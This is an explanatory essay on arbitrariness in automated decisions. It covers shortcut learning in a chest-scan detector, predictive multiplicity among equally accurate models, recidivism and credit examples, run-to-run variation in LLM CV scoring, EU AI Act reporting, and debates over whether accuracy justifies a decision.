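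To check whether this mattered, the researchers built training sets that differed only in the split of pneumonia cases between the two hospital systems. The table shows the AUC for three of them.

| Share of scans with pneumonia | New scans from the same hospitals | Scans from Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at each | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

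When a scan's origin predicted pneumonia more strongly, the network did better on scans from the hospitals it was trained on, but not on scans from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those scans showed pneumonia, but the gap in the last two rows is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

The usual retelling gives the word PORTABLE a larger role than this evidence supports. Creel and Hellman write that the system recognised only the stamp that scanners in ambulances put on their images. In the study, the portable scans with a recorded origin came from hospital wards and the emergency department, and Zech and colleagues mention reliance on portable scanners only as something a network could learn. A blog post on the work, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, includes a heat map in which the word and other marks near the edge of the image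 raise the score of one scan.

Under Creel and Hellman's standard, a hospital would not be acting arbitrarily if it bought this simplified detector because of excellent test results. It would be acting arbitrarily if it kept using the detector after learning that the results did not hold for its own patients and that a better tool was available. Using the same software can be arbitrary in one hospital and not in another, or become arbitrary when new evidence arrives.

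### Reasons relevant to the person's case

Endicott defines a decision as arbitrary when no reasons in its favour distinguish it from an unreasoned choice. He adds a narrower definition for government, under which a decision is arbitrary if the law ought to demand some justification beyond the fact that the official made it, and no such justification exists. In this narrower sense, the official does not get to choose which reasons count. Selling a public asset for a bribe may be an effective way for an official to achieve his own aim, but Endicott still calls the sale arbitrary because the law ought to treat a bribe as no reason at all.

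In scoring, it is hard to say what makes a fact about someone relevant. If a fact is relevant whenever it helps predict the outcome, then buying generic brands is relevant to a loan decision, and this sense of "arbitrary" adds very little to the previous one. Critics who want it to add more need a stricter standard of relevance, and Barocas and colleagues discuss two candidates.

One standard is that the fact must help to cause the outcome. They return to the coach who picks runners by shoe colour, and suppose that the only local shop sells small sizes in red and large sizes in blue. If runners with bigger feet are faster, blue shoes will reliably pick out fast runners, although the colour doesn't affect their speed. Generic brands are probably similar, since buying cheap cereal does not make anyone default, but a tight budget may lead to both. By this standard, the higher rate is arbitrary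 even if the prediction is sound. A lender could reply that it cannot observe the budget directly and that the cereal is the best evidence it has.

The other possible standard is that people should be judged only on things they are responsible for. Many American states limit how far car insurers can use extraordinary events, such as the death of a spouse, even though these events may predict claims. This standard favors the lender more, because shoppers choose their cereal. But it would be odd to hold people responsible for being thrifty and then charge them more for it. Barocas and colleagues also concede that nobody could apply the standard fully, since most useful facts about a person, such as income, are only partly the result of choice.

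The PORTABLE stamp raises the same problem. Doctors often order a portable scan because a patient is too unstable to go to the radiology department, so the stamp carries some information about how ill the patient is. But the doctor wanted the software to read the lungs, and the stamp is a poor basis for that reading.

In the lottery, the lender may have a good reason for drawing lots, but it has no reason to refuse one applicant rather than another. With the unexplained model, nobody can tell whether a relevant reason exists. *Witnessing Arbitrariness*, an article about the Canadian case *Roncarelli v. Duplessis*, describes giving reasons as a practice that keeps officials from acting arbitrarily. An agency that relied on the unexplained model would lose that safeguard, but its decisions might still rest on good grounds.

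### Accidents of model building

Developers make many choices that have nothing to do with the people they will score. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) sorts these choices by how much the developer knows about their effects. An intentional choice aims at a known effect, such as using a simple model so that people can understand it. A conventional choice follows habit or convenience, such as copying a popular design without checking whether it suits the task. An arbitrary choice has an effect that nobody can predict before the model is trained. According to the paper, most real choices are a mixture of these types.

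Their standard example of an arbitrary choice is the random seed, a number that determines the chance steps in training, such as the order in which the software reads its examples. Suppose the invented lender replaces its formula with a neural network. The woman's score is 19% with one seed, and she gets the loan, but 23% with another, and she does not. If the two networks are equally accurate and profitable, the lender has no reason to prefer either. Neither is ill-suited to the lender's aim, yet her result depends on a number that somebody may have chosen without thought.

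The PORTABLE detector also depends on an accident of this broader kind, because it would have learned something else from another set of hospitals. Creel and Hellman call its fault overfitting, which means learning chance patterns that do not hold for new examples. Zech and colleagues prefer to distinguish the fault from overfitting, since their networks did well on new scans from the same hospitals. The pattern was real at those hospitals but failed elsewhere. Such a fault is harder to catch than overfitting, because the usual test on held-back data from the same source would not reveal it.

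### The five cases compared

The verdicts below assume that both lenders and the owner of the unexplained model want profit, the manager wants good workers, and the hospital wants to find pneumonia.

| | Unpredictable to the person | No rule | Ill-suited to the aim | No relevant reason | Accident of building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan lottery | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Purple shoelaces | Unless people know the rule | No | Yes | Yes | No |
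| PORTABLE detector | Unless people know the rule | No | At hospitals where the pattern fails | If prediction is not enough | Yes |
| Generic-brand rate | Unless people know the rule | No | No | If prediction is not enough | If equally accurate models would ignore brands |
| Unexplained model | Yes | No, if a rule can be one that nobody understands | No | Nobody can tell | Unknown without building other models |

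The lottery is not classed as an accident in the last column because the lender uses chance deliberately and makes a new draw each time. A random seed introduces chance only once, so the finished model may refuse the same person every time she applies.

### Treating like cases alike

Many people would say that arbitrary decisions are wrong because like cases should be treated alike. In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), the law professor Peter Westen argued that this principle has no content of its own. No two people are alike in every respect, so applying the principle requires an outside standard for which similarities matter. Westen argued that this standard already determines how to treat each person, so the principle of equality adds nothing.

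Whether the invented lender treats like cases alike depends on what makes applicants alike. It does if they are alike when they have the same score, since applicants with the same score get the same decision. But if they are alike when they would repay, the lender treats like cases differently, because at its 20% threshold it refuses 175 of the 800 good borrowers and approves the rest.

Creel and Hellman use Westen's point to argue that the principle of treating like cases alike does not add another sense of arbitrariness. The principle might require a decider to apply its rule consistently, which software normally does. Or it might require the rule itself to treat people alike if they are alike for the rule's purpose. In their example, a man and a woman are equally good at making widgets, but software meant to find the best widget makers selects only the woman. The software has treated like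 cases differently, but this just means that it is worse at finding widget makers than it could be, so the complaint is again that it serves the decider's aim poorly.

Legal scholars who disagreed with Westen replied that he had shown only that equality is not enough by itself. They argued that equality is still useful because it makes differences in treatment matter. This helps when a formula is secret. If two applicants compare nearly identical files and find that only one of them got a loan, they have grounds to ask why, even though neither can name the rule that the lender broke.

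The principle is also easier to apply to public agencies than to private firms. Under Florida's benefits law, for example, relatives applying for a child already belonged in the same group as other eligible applicants. A private lender mostly chooses its own purpose, and so largely chooses who counts as alike.

### Error, bias, opacity and randomness

Arbitrariness is different from error and other faults, though critics often confuse them. An error is a wrong result, and even a sensible method produces some. The hypothetical lender's method, for example, refuses some people who would have repaid. An arbitrary method can also produce a right result, as when an employer hires people for wearing purple shoelaces and the best applicant happens to be wearing them.

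Bias is a tendency to disadvantage a group, and it can serve the decision-maker's aim. Creel and Hellman note that race and sex sometimes correlate with traits an employer wants, so an employer who used them might be acting rationally. They hold that such an employer wrongs the people it rejects, but not because its decisions are arbitrary. The shoelace rule, by contrast, could be senseless and still affect every group equally.

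Opacity concerns what people can find out about a rule. The manager's shoelace rule would be just as arbitrary if he published it on the company's website, and a secret formula may be excellent. Creel and Hellman say that laws requiring lenders to explain refusals have uses other than preventing arbitrariness, such as exposing forbidden factors, helping applicants improve their chances and letting them correct false data. A lender could meet all these goals while using a rule that makes little sense. Opacity makes arbitrariness harder to detect, though, which may be why the two complaints often appear together.

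Randomness is the use of chance, and a random decision need not be arbitrary. A lender with ten loans to give and a hundred equally good applicants, for example, might have a reason to choose among them by chance. Ganesh and colleagues use the word "randomness" only for chance that developers introduce and control on purpose, to distinguish it from uncontrolled chance. An arbitrary decision also need not involve chance, since the manager's decisions are arbitrary even though he always follows his rule.

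### What a separate check would have to find

Under Creel and Hellman's preferred meaning, a decision is arbitrary only when the method is ill-suited to the decider's aim. This matters for Citron and Pasquale's proposal because a system that serves its user's aim well could then never be arbitrary. The lender with the generic-brand rate could answer a charge of arbitrariness with its default figures, and the owner of the unexplained model could show that its predictions are profitable. An auditor could confirm both answers by measuring accuracy and comparing profits, without asking anything about the people the systems had scored.

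A regulator who wants to check for arbitrariness as well as performance therefore needs a definition of arbitrariness that is separate from performance. The regulator could ask whether the software follows the rule that is supposed to govern it, which would have caught the Florida form. The regulator could also ask whether a particular fact about someone ought to count. That would call the generic-brand rate into question, but it would first require a standard of relevance that is not just predictive power. Finally, the regulator could ask whether a result depends on an accident of how the model was built. To find out, someone would have to train other models that perform equally well and see whether they agree about the same person.

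## When equally accurate models disagree about a person

Researchers have trained groups of models with similar accuracy on data about loans, students, online posts and prison releases, and compared their predictions case by case. They often find that the models give conflicting predictions for the same person, which they call predictive multiplicity. In three of the experiments below, between about 30% and 52% of cases could have received a different prediction from another model of similar accuracy. But any two of those models may agree about most people, so the size of the problem depends partly on how one measures it.

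### Why one dataset supports many models

Ganesh and colleagues trace multiplicity to two ways data lose information. A borrower's file leaves out much of what determines whether they repay a loan, so two borrowers with identical files can have different outcomes. A lender also has only a limited number of files to learn from.

Suppose that only 40 of the invented lender's 50,000 past borrowers closely resemble the woman with the 23% score, and that eight of them defaulted. Their default rate is 20%, exactly the lender's threshold, but two fewer defaults would make it 15% and two more would make it 25%. With so few close matches, a model's estimate for her also depends on borrowers who resemble her less, and different models weigh those borrowers differently. The difference hardly affects overall accuracy, since refusing all 40 instead of approving them would lower accuracy over the 50,000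 records by less than 0.05 percentage points.

Which model the lender gets then depends on the random seed, the sample of old loans and other design choices, including settings such as how many questions in a row a decision tree may ask. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) tested how much the sample matters. They created artificial data in which half the cases had random outcomes that no model could predict. When they trained 10,000 decision trees on one fixed sample, changing only seeds and settings, the trees made similar predictions even for the random cases. When they drew a new random selection from that sample for each tree, 200 trees were enough to reveal most of the disagreement. A developer who keeps retraining on the same records may therefore miss many people whose result could have been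 different.

With larger models, changing only the random seed can change many decisions. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) adapted language models to detect toxic posts and found that changing the seed could change the verdict on about 30% of posts. Not all of these posts were borderline, since the models sometimes disagreed about posts on which human annotators had been unanimous. The models also disagreed more often about posts that mentioned LGBTQ topics than about posts tagged as misogynistic or misandrist.

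### Measuring disagreement

Researchers call the group of good models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime. If L(h) is the share of people that model h gets wrong, and h* is the best model of the chosen kind, then:

Rashomon set = all models h of that kind with L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε

Whoever defines the set chooses the margin ε. If the best model is wrong about 10% of people and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong about 11% or fewer. Some papers, such as *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026), start from a model that performs satisfactorily instead of the best one.

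Marx, Calmon and Ustun gave the field its first standard measures in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020). They found conflicting predictions in data on income and recidivism, and argued that developers should report them as routinely as error rates. Two of their measures describe a whole population of n people:

ambiguity = (number of people about whom at least two models in the set disagree) / n

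discrepancy = the largest value, over all models h in the set, of (number of people about whom h and the model in use disagree) / n

Ambiguity shows how many people could have had a different result under some other good model. Discrepancy shows how many results could change if the developer switched to one particular alternative. Cooper and colleagues later added a measure for a single person, self-consistency, which is the chance that two models trained in the same way on different samples agree about that person. For a fixed group of K models, it becomes:

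self-consistency = (number of pairs of models that agree about the person) / (K(K − 1)/2)

Two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree about as many as 20% of people or about none. Suppose each makes a yes-or-no prediction about the same 1,000 people and gets 100 wrong. The models disagree about a person only when exactly one of them is wrong, so if both are wrong about k people, they disagree about (100 − k) + (100 − k) = 200 − 2k people. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they never disagree. If they share no mistakes, they disagree about 200 people. If their mistakes are independent, k is about 10 (10% of 10% of 1,000), and they disagree about roughly 180 people.

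With more models, the measures can differ greatly. The table compares ten models that have no mistakes in common with ten that make exactly the same mistakes.

| | No shared mistakes | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 90% | 90% |
| Ambiguity | 100% | 0% |
| Discrepancy | 20% | 0% |
| Average self-consistency | 80% | 100% |

In the first column, exactly one of the ten models is wrong about each person, so everyone has a conflicting prediction even though the other nine are right. A high ambiguity figure therefore does not show that everyone's result is close to a coin toss.

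### Agreement among models of reoffending

Real models learn from the same records and tend to share mistakes. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), Singh and Castillo measured this overlap by studying RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether someone will return to prison for a new crime within five years of release. Prison staff consider its ratings when they advise on parole and sentence conditions.

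The researchers used records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, with 43 facts about each person. They trained simple models that add up whole-number points and compare the total with a threshold. They did not allow progress in prison to raise a score. They then searched the models within one percentage point of the best for those with small gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They found 78 such models and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019.

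Two models picked at random from the 78 agreed about 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people. Most disagreements were about people with scores close to the threshold. The points the models gave for the same fact varied considerably, so their agreement was not due to their being near copies of each other.

Singh and Castillo compared this result with the worst case. If r of K models misjudge a person, then r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. The total is largest when mistakes are spread as evenly as possible over people, which gives a lower limit on agreement:

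average self-consistency ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

Here μ is the average number of models that misjudge a person, and δ is the fractional part of μ. For two models that are each wrong 10% of the time, μ and δ are both 0.2 and the minimum agreement is 80%, which matches the maximum of 200 disagreements in 1,000. The Catalan search started from models that misjudged 35% of the people released in 2019. For 78 models with that error rate, the minimum agreement is only 54%, far below the 91% that the researchers observed.

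This is good evidence that having many equally accurate models need not lead to widespread disagreement. But for the other 30% or so, about 560 of the 1,881 people, at least one model gave a different prediction. Because the models agreed so much and still made many errors, they were also often wrong about the same people. A person whom all 78 models rate as high risk may never reoffend, but has no conflicting prediction to point to.

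The 78 models are also only part of the Rashomon set. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that the search, which stopped at a time limit, cannot establish whether some other good model would change a given person's result. They suggest that the requirements about progress and group gaps may have made the models more alike. Frohnapfel and colleagues used an algorithm that lists every good model of one simple type on American data from the recidivism tool COMPAS. It found over two million decision trees, with an ambiguity of 52%. A sample of only 500 trees had an ambiguity of 48%.

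Models can also reach the same result for different reasons, which *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls decision-basis multiplicity. Two models might both refuse the woman with the 23% score, one mainly because of her missed payment and the other because of her credit use. The explanation she received would then depend on which model the lender used, even though the decision would not. If she were advised to reduce her credit use and spent a year doing so, but the lender meanwhile switched to the model that relied mainly on the missed payment, the advice would have been useless. According to the paper, the usual methods for ranking the facts behind a prediction give only indirect evidence of how a model works.

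### Fairness corrections and disagreement

Long, Hsu and colleagues found in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) that making models fairer to groups can make individual results more arbitrary. They trained models to predict students' performance, changing only the random seed, and the models mostly agreed. After they applied a standard correction that reduces gaps in error rates between groups, predictions for about half of the students were still consistent, but for 20% they were comparable to a coin flip.

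The usual performance figures did not show this. In data from a Brazilian college entrance exam, the corrections reduced the average gap in error rates between racial groups from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. A developer looking only at those figures would have considered the corrections a success.

The paper explains the effect with a simple case. Suppose one cut-off on a test makes the fewest mistakes but treats two groups too unequally, so a fairness limit rules it out. The best remaining cut-offs may be one slightly higher and one slightly lower, equally accurate and equally fair. There was only one best choice before the limit was applied, but now the outcome for everyone who scores between the two cut-offs depends on which one the developer picks.

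Correcting models for fairness does not always make them disagree more. One correction method tested by Long and colleagues produced models that agreed on 90% of people, and the Catalan models agreed well despite meeting a fairness requirement. The amount of disagreement seems to depend on both the type of model and the way fairness is imposed, so a developer would have to measure it again after each correction.

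The same is true of calibration, a routine adjustment that rescales scores so that, for example, about 20% of people with a 20% score default. In *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, Cavus (2026) tested calibration on nine credit-risk datasets. It reduced disagreement when the original scores were badly off, but when they were already good, it could increase disagreement and make the scores less reliable because it picked up chance patterns in small samples.

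### Language models that score the same CV twice

A single language model can give the same CV different scores on different runs because it chooses its words partly at random. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni et al., 2026) measured this by running 572 CVs through two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, seven times with identical instructions. Each model rated the CVs on seven criteria, such as required skills and seniority, and a fixed formula turned the ratings into a score out of 100. The study also tested JEV and Laya, which return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text.

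| | Typical variation in a CV's score (points) | Changed "fit" or "not fit" labels | Top-five candidates who missed the shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.1 | 5.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.4 | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| JEV | 0.5 | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Laya | 0 | 0% | 0% |

For the last column, the researchers found the five CVs with the highest average score in each pool of candidates, then counted how often a single run left one of them out of its own top five. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a typical run left out about one of the five. Its scores varied very little between runs, but a small change can move a candidate near the cut-off into or out of the top five. Some of the instability came from ties, because the language models gave coarser scores. An employer could not switch the randomness off, because the setting that controls it cannot be changed while these models' reasoning mode is on.

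Laya's results show that repeatability is not enough. It gave identical scores on every run, but adding only a name to its top-five CVs pushed 16% to 24% of them off the shortlist, depending on the kind of name. A candidate would have no more reason to accept that result than one that changed from run to run.

Other recent tests also found instability concentrated in some cases. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared repeated ratings of résumés for 39 combinations of model and job type. Ratings changed significantly between runs in 13 combinations, when chance alone would have produced about two, and the largest shift was 9.1 points. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), JEV graded one set of answers five times, and about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once. Its average probability in each of those cases was within 10 percentage points of 50%. As in Catalonia, the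 unstable cases were close to the cutoff, so an employer could identify many of them by running the software several times.

Such tests should change only details that should not affect the decision. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), a paper on automated job interviews, points out that rewording an answer may change the evidence, because the employer may want to assess how clearly applicants communicate.

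### Averaging, abstaining and choosing the lowest risk

The simplest remedy is to average the scores of many models. The woman's scores from the two seeds, 19% and 23%, would average 21%, so the lender would refuse her. Long and colleagues proved that two separate averages of m models rapidly become alike as m grows. For simple averages, the chance that they differ by ν or more about a given person is at most:

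4 × e^(−ν²m/2)

A developer would need about 880 models to push this limit below 5% for a difference of 10 percentage points. In practice, averaging 30 models on the Brazilian data, and 17 on data about American high-school students, was enough to bring the variation back to its level before the fairness correction.

Averaging models takes more computing time and makes decisions harder to explain, since no single formula produced the score. It also does not guarantee fairness, because an average of models that each satisfy a fairness limit may break that limit, although this did not happen in the experiments.

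*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) describes another approach, which uses the disagreements to find mistakes. The software finds the two models that disagree most, checks them against records with known outcomes, corrects the one that did worse where they disagreed, and repeats the process. Suppose one model gives a group of borrowers a 15% chance of default and another gives them 30%. If 28% of similar past borrowers defaulted, the first model needs correcting. In the paper's experiments, the method often brought disagreement close to zero, with competitive accuracy. The method weakens the claim that the choice between such models is arbitrary, because more evidence can sometimes show that one of them is wrong.

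Another step in the method is harder to defend to the people affected. If a person's recorded outcome strongly contradicts the average prediction of the good models, the software can reverse that outcome in the training data. A borrower who repaid despite a confident prediction of default would then count as a defaulter. This may remove recording errors and make the models more consistent, but it also discards evidence about people whose outcomes differed from the predictions.

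Software that can abstain decides a case only when enough good models agree, and leaves the rest to a person. If Catalan prisons required all 78 models to agree, about 560 of the 1,881 cases would go to staff without a rating. A looser rule would refer fewer people but leave more conflicts unexamined. Referral takes time, and it helps only if the reviewer has information that the models lack. The delays would probably fall more on people from minority groups, since Haghighat and colleagues cite earlier findings that conflicting predictions disproportionately affect them.

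Singh and Castillo instead propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the good models assigns. They tested the rule on the people released in 2019, 29% of whom returned to prison.

| | RisCanvi now | Average starting model | Lowest-risk rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.5% | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Wrongly rated high risk, among those who did not return | 5.2% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| Wrongly rated low risk, among those who returned | 84.3% | 17.0% | 31.1% |

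RisCanvi's accuracy looks good mainly because it predicts that almost everyone will stay out of prison, and most people do. Compared with the average starting model, the lowest-risk rule would wrongly rate about 200 fewer people as high risk and miss about 75 more who returned to prison. Some of that difference may come from the search for fairer models rather than the rule itself.

Singh and Castillo base their argument on the criminal law principle that doubt should favour the defendant. They call the policy a "built-in appeal" that succeeds automatically, because a prisoner cannot see the scoring rule or find out that an equally good one would have been more lenient. They accept that the policy reduces public safety, and they limit their argument to punitive decisions.

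The rule also becomes more lenient with every model added to the set. It would give everyone a low-risk rating if applied to the ten models that share no mistakes, because for each person who goes on to reoffend, exactly one model wrongly predicts that they won't. An agency would therefore have to justify its choice of models. The equivalent rule for the invented lender would be to approve every applicant whom at least one good model approves, and each extra default would cost the lender $5,000.

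### Reporting conflict under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and access to essential services, to have an "appropriate level of accuracy". Their developers must also document accuracy "for specific persons" and, when appropriate, tell the organisations that use the systems how they perform for those persons. In February 2026, Frohnapfel and colleagues proposed using predictive multiplicity to meet these duties. They argue that if models with good overall accuracy make sharply conflicting predictions about someone, none of them can make a reliable prediction for that person.

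Their measure is the conflict ratio, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of good models that predict each outcome:

conflict ratio = min(n₁, n₀) / (n₁ + n₀)

The conflict ratio runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. Suppose the lender keeps 250 good models, of which 140 would refuse the woman and 110 would approve her. Her conflict ratio is 110/250, or 0.44. The proposal also includes a version of ambiguity that counts only people whose ratio exceeds a chosen level, such as 0.4, so one dissenting model is not enough for a person to be counted.

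Developers would train a few hundred models on varied samples and settings, keep the accurate ones, and supply them as a tool. The bank, employer or agency using the system could then calculate the ratio for each new applicant and involve a person when the ratio was high. Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that this last step goes beyond what the Act currently requires of users.

The legal argument is open to dispute. The Act's full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a developer could reply that separate accuracy figures for women, older applicants and other groups are enough. The technical standards that will specify how to measure accuracy were unfinished when the paper appeared.

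The choice of margin is another weakness. In the paper's experiment on employment data, the best model was 77.6% accurate, and the researchers accepted any model within ten percentage points of it. A company could reasonably say that a model with 68% accuracy is not comparable to one with 78%, so a disagreement between them proves little. A narrower margin would make a high ratio more convincing, but a ratio of zero might still mean only that the developer had not found the models that disagree.

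Under the proposal, the information goes to the organisation that makes the decision. A refused applicant would benefit if that organisation acted on a high ratio, but might not learn of it.

### A threat to justification, or a chance to choose

Haghighat and colleagues borrow the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for the most worrying view of multiplicity. If one model refuses a loan and an equally accurate one would approve it, the lender cannot cite accuracy as its reason for following the first. Gomez and colleagues compare such a model to a judge who decides cases by flipping a coin. They call the comparison imperfect, and the Catalan results suggest one reason. For nearly 70% of people there, the choice among the 78 models made no difference. The comparison fits people close to the threshold better. Ganesh and colleagues add that such arbitrariness matters less where people can try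 elsewhere, as job applicants often can, and some researchers favour deliberate randomness in those settings.

The more optimistic view is that when many models are equally accurate, a developer can choose the one that disadvantages minority groups least without giving up accuracy. American lawyers call such a model a less discriminatory alternative, and some legal scholars argue that companies have a duty to look for one. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a search for mortgage lenders that needs relatively few resources. Lenders would first compare different types of model, and could then fine-tune the settings of one type if they had the resources. The paper also reports that a related method, which builds fairness into training, reduced racial disparities in loan approvals by 13% in earlier work without making the system less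 accurate.

"Equally accurate" usually means accurate to within a margin, so the fairer model may be slightly less accurate. The gain in fairness can also be small. Singh and Castillo's search reduced the largest gap in error rates between groups to about five percentage points on the 2019 releases, but the average gap for the starting models was already only about six. Developers who are free to choose a fairer model can also choose one that is merely convenient. Ganesh and colleagues describe searches for models that pass a fairness test without being fair in any broader sense. Cavus warns that someone could pick a calibration method to change one applicant's result while the overall figures still satisfied an auditor.

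A lender that picks the fairest of its accurate models has a good reason to use that model. It has a weaker justification for rejecting an applicant whom another model would have approved, especially if the other model was just as fair. All 78 Catalan models had passed the same fairness search, yet they disagreed about roughly 30% of the people they rated.

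## Whether accuracy is enough to justify a decision

A lender can cite its model's accuracy when a regulator asks why it uses the model. The same figure is a weaker answer to a borrower who asks why the lender refused her, especially if an equally accurate model would have approved her. The argument that accuracy is not enough goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone whose decision seriously burdens a person owes that person a justification.
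2. A system's accuracy may justify an institution in using the system, but it does not justify a particular result to the person who has to live with it.
3. So accuracy is not enough to justify the decision.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so someone who thinks accuracy is enough has to reject one of them. Creel and Hellman give a reason to doubt the first premise, at least for private lenders and employers. Defenders of statistical prediction usually dispute the second.

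### Whether a lender owes applicants a good reason

Creel and Hellman argue that a single arbitrary refusal usually wrongs nobody. A lender that wants profit might rely on a poor formula that turns away many people who would have repaid. The formula is arbitrary in their preferred sense because it serves the lender's own aim badly. That would wrong a refused borrower only if the lender owed her a duty to pursue its profit efficiently. Creel and Hellman find this duty odd, because people do not normally owe it to others to manage their own affairs well. The lender should consider her interests, which may sometimes outweigh its own, but this does not oblige it to serve its own interests well. So although the formula is bad for both of them, it violates no right of hers.

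Creel and Hellman allow for exceptions. An employer that advertises certain qualifications and then ignores them may wrong an applicant who chose that job over others because she had those qualifications, although they are unsure whether such reliance is usually enough to make the decision wrong. An employer also wrongs applicants if it breaks a promise about how it will choose or rejects them for their race, whether or not its method is arbitrary. Creel and Hellman confine their claim to fields in which nothing prescribes the criteria for a decision, and they think the case is different when most lenders refuse the same person.

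A borrower could restate her complaint without claiming that the lender owes her efficiency. She could say that the lender may impose a serious burden on her only for a good enough reason, that its only reason is to make a profit, and that its formula doesn't help it make one. Creel and Hellman accept very similar reasoning about people whom most lenders exclude, because they hold that harm on that scale needs a justification and that an arbitrary tool cannot provide one. So they and the borrower mainly disagree about how much harm a single refusal does. If she can get a similar loan from another lender the next day, the refusal does little harm and her argument doesn't apply. But if she loses a house because the seller will not wait, one refusal may be serious enough.

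In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas and colleagues argue that people would not tolerate an employer that chose its staff by tossing a coin, because this disrespects applicants by ignoring how much the decision matters to them. Creel and Hellman could reply that an employer might toss a coin because it thinks this is the fairest way to share out jobs, and that an applicant can understand that reason even if she disagrees.

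### The duties of public bodies

Public bodies cannot use Creel and Hellman's argument so easily, because they do not choose their own aims. A legislature sets a parole board's aims, and a board that pursues them badly fails in a duty it already has. Prisoners also cannot apply to a different board. According to Barocas and colleagues, the law requires government to act on a rational basis because government has a monopoly over many important decisions.

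*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists four factors that make justification more important: the decision maker is a public body, people have little choice about whom they deal with, the consequences are severe, and the decision imposes a burden, such as detention, instead of withholding an opportunity, such as a university place. A case can score high on some of these and low on others. Private companies run the SAT and GRE, for example, but applicants to universities that require them usually have no alternative. The woman with the 23% score is in the middle. A loan is an opportunity and she can try other lenders, but being refused may matter a great deal to her.

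### A moral right to an explanation

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a complex model to evaluate its schoolteachers, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh discusses the case in *The Right to Explanation* and argues that people have a moral right to an explanation of such decisions. On her account, something is a right if it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, nothing else would protect that interest equally well, and the burden on others is tolerable.

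The interest she has in mind is "informed self-advocacy", the ability to influence the rules, plan to meet them, and get mistakes and unfairness corrected. People need this ability most in institutions they cannot realistically avoid. She includes private institutions that distribute goods people need for a fair chance in life, so her argument could apply to a credit bureau as well as a benefits office.

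Vredenburgh argues that people can need an explanation as well as evidence that something has gone wrong, even if the evidence is easier to provide. Her example is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. All of the employers used a personality test, and all rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. But most applicants who learned only that they had scored "red" would not know what the test was supposed to measure or whether it was relevant to the job. To challenge the result, they would need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant. Vredenburgh adds that the case does not show that employers owe an explanation for every hiring decision.

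She asks institutions to give the general rule behind a decision and the main reasons for it, and to tell people what usually leads to the outcome the rule rewards. She does not ask them to trace every step the software took. If the software is too complex to have an obvious rule, its owner can build a simpler model that mostly gives the same answers and use that to explain it.

This supports the first premise only in part, because an explanation may reveal a bad reason. Vredenburgh says her proposal demands less than a public justification, which would have to give reasons sufficient to persuade any reasonable citizen. A lender that told the woman its rule and its main reason for it would satisfy her proposal, even if the reason was poor. The woman would then know what to object to, but she would need a further principle to show that the lender had to change its decision.

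Two other proposals are meant to give a fuller account of what the decision maker owes her. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* that decision makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about. A lender that cannot tell what its model took into account may be unable to fulfil them. This avoids Creel and Hellman's objection, because the duty to consider an applicant properly does not depend on how well the lender serves its own interests. The argument leaves open how much consideration a lender owes each of 50,000 applicants. Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base the right to an explanation on trust. People who hand over their data cannot foresee every use a company will make of it, so their consent is incomplete, and the company has to be ready to explain itself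 afterwards.

Other philosophers doubt that any such right exists. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that explanations are sometimes valuable but argue that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unworkable or badly targeted. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead. Someone who takes this view could still accept the first premise, saying that the woman is owed a justification and that evidence of the system's good results provides it.

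### Whether accuracy justifies using a system

The law professor Margot Kaminski separates three kinds of concern about automated decisions in *Binary Governance*. Instrumental concerns are about bad consequences, such as error and bias. For the woman with the 23% score, the question is whether 23% is accurate. Dignitary concerns are about people's dignity and autonomy, and here the question is whether the lender has treated her as a person or merely as a file. Justificatory concerns are about whether the system's reasoning is legitimate, which in her case means asking whether the lender should count a missed payment, or a habit of buying generic brands, against anyone.

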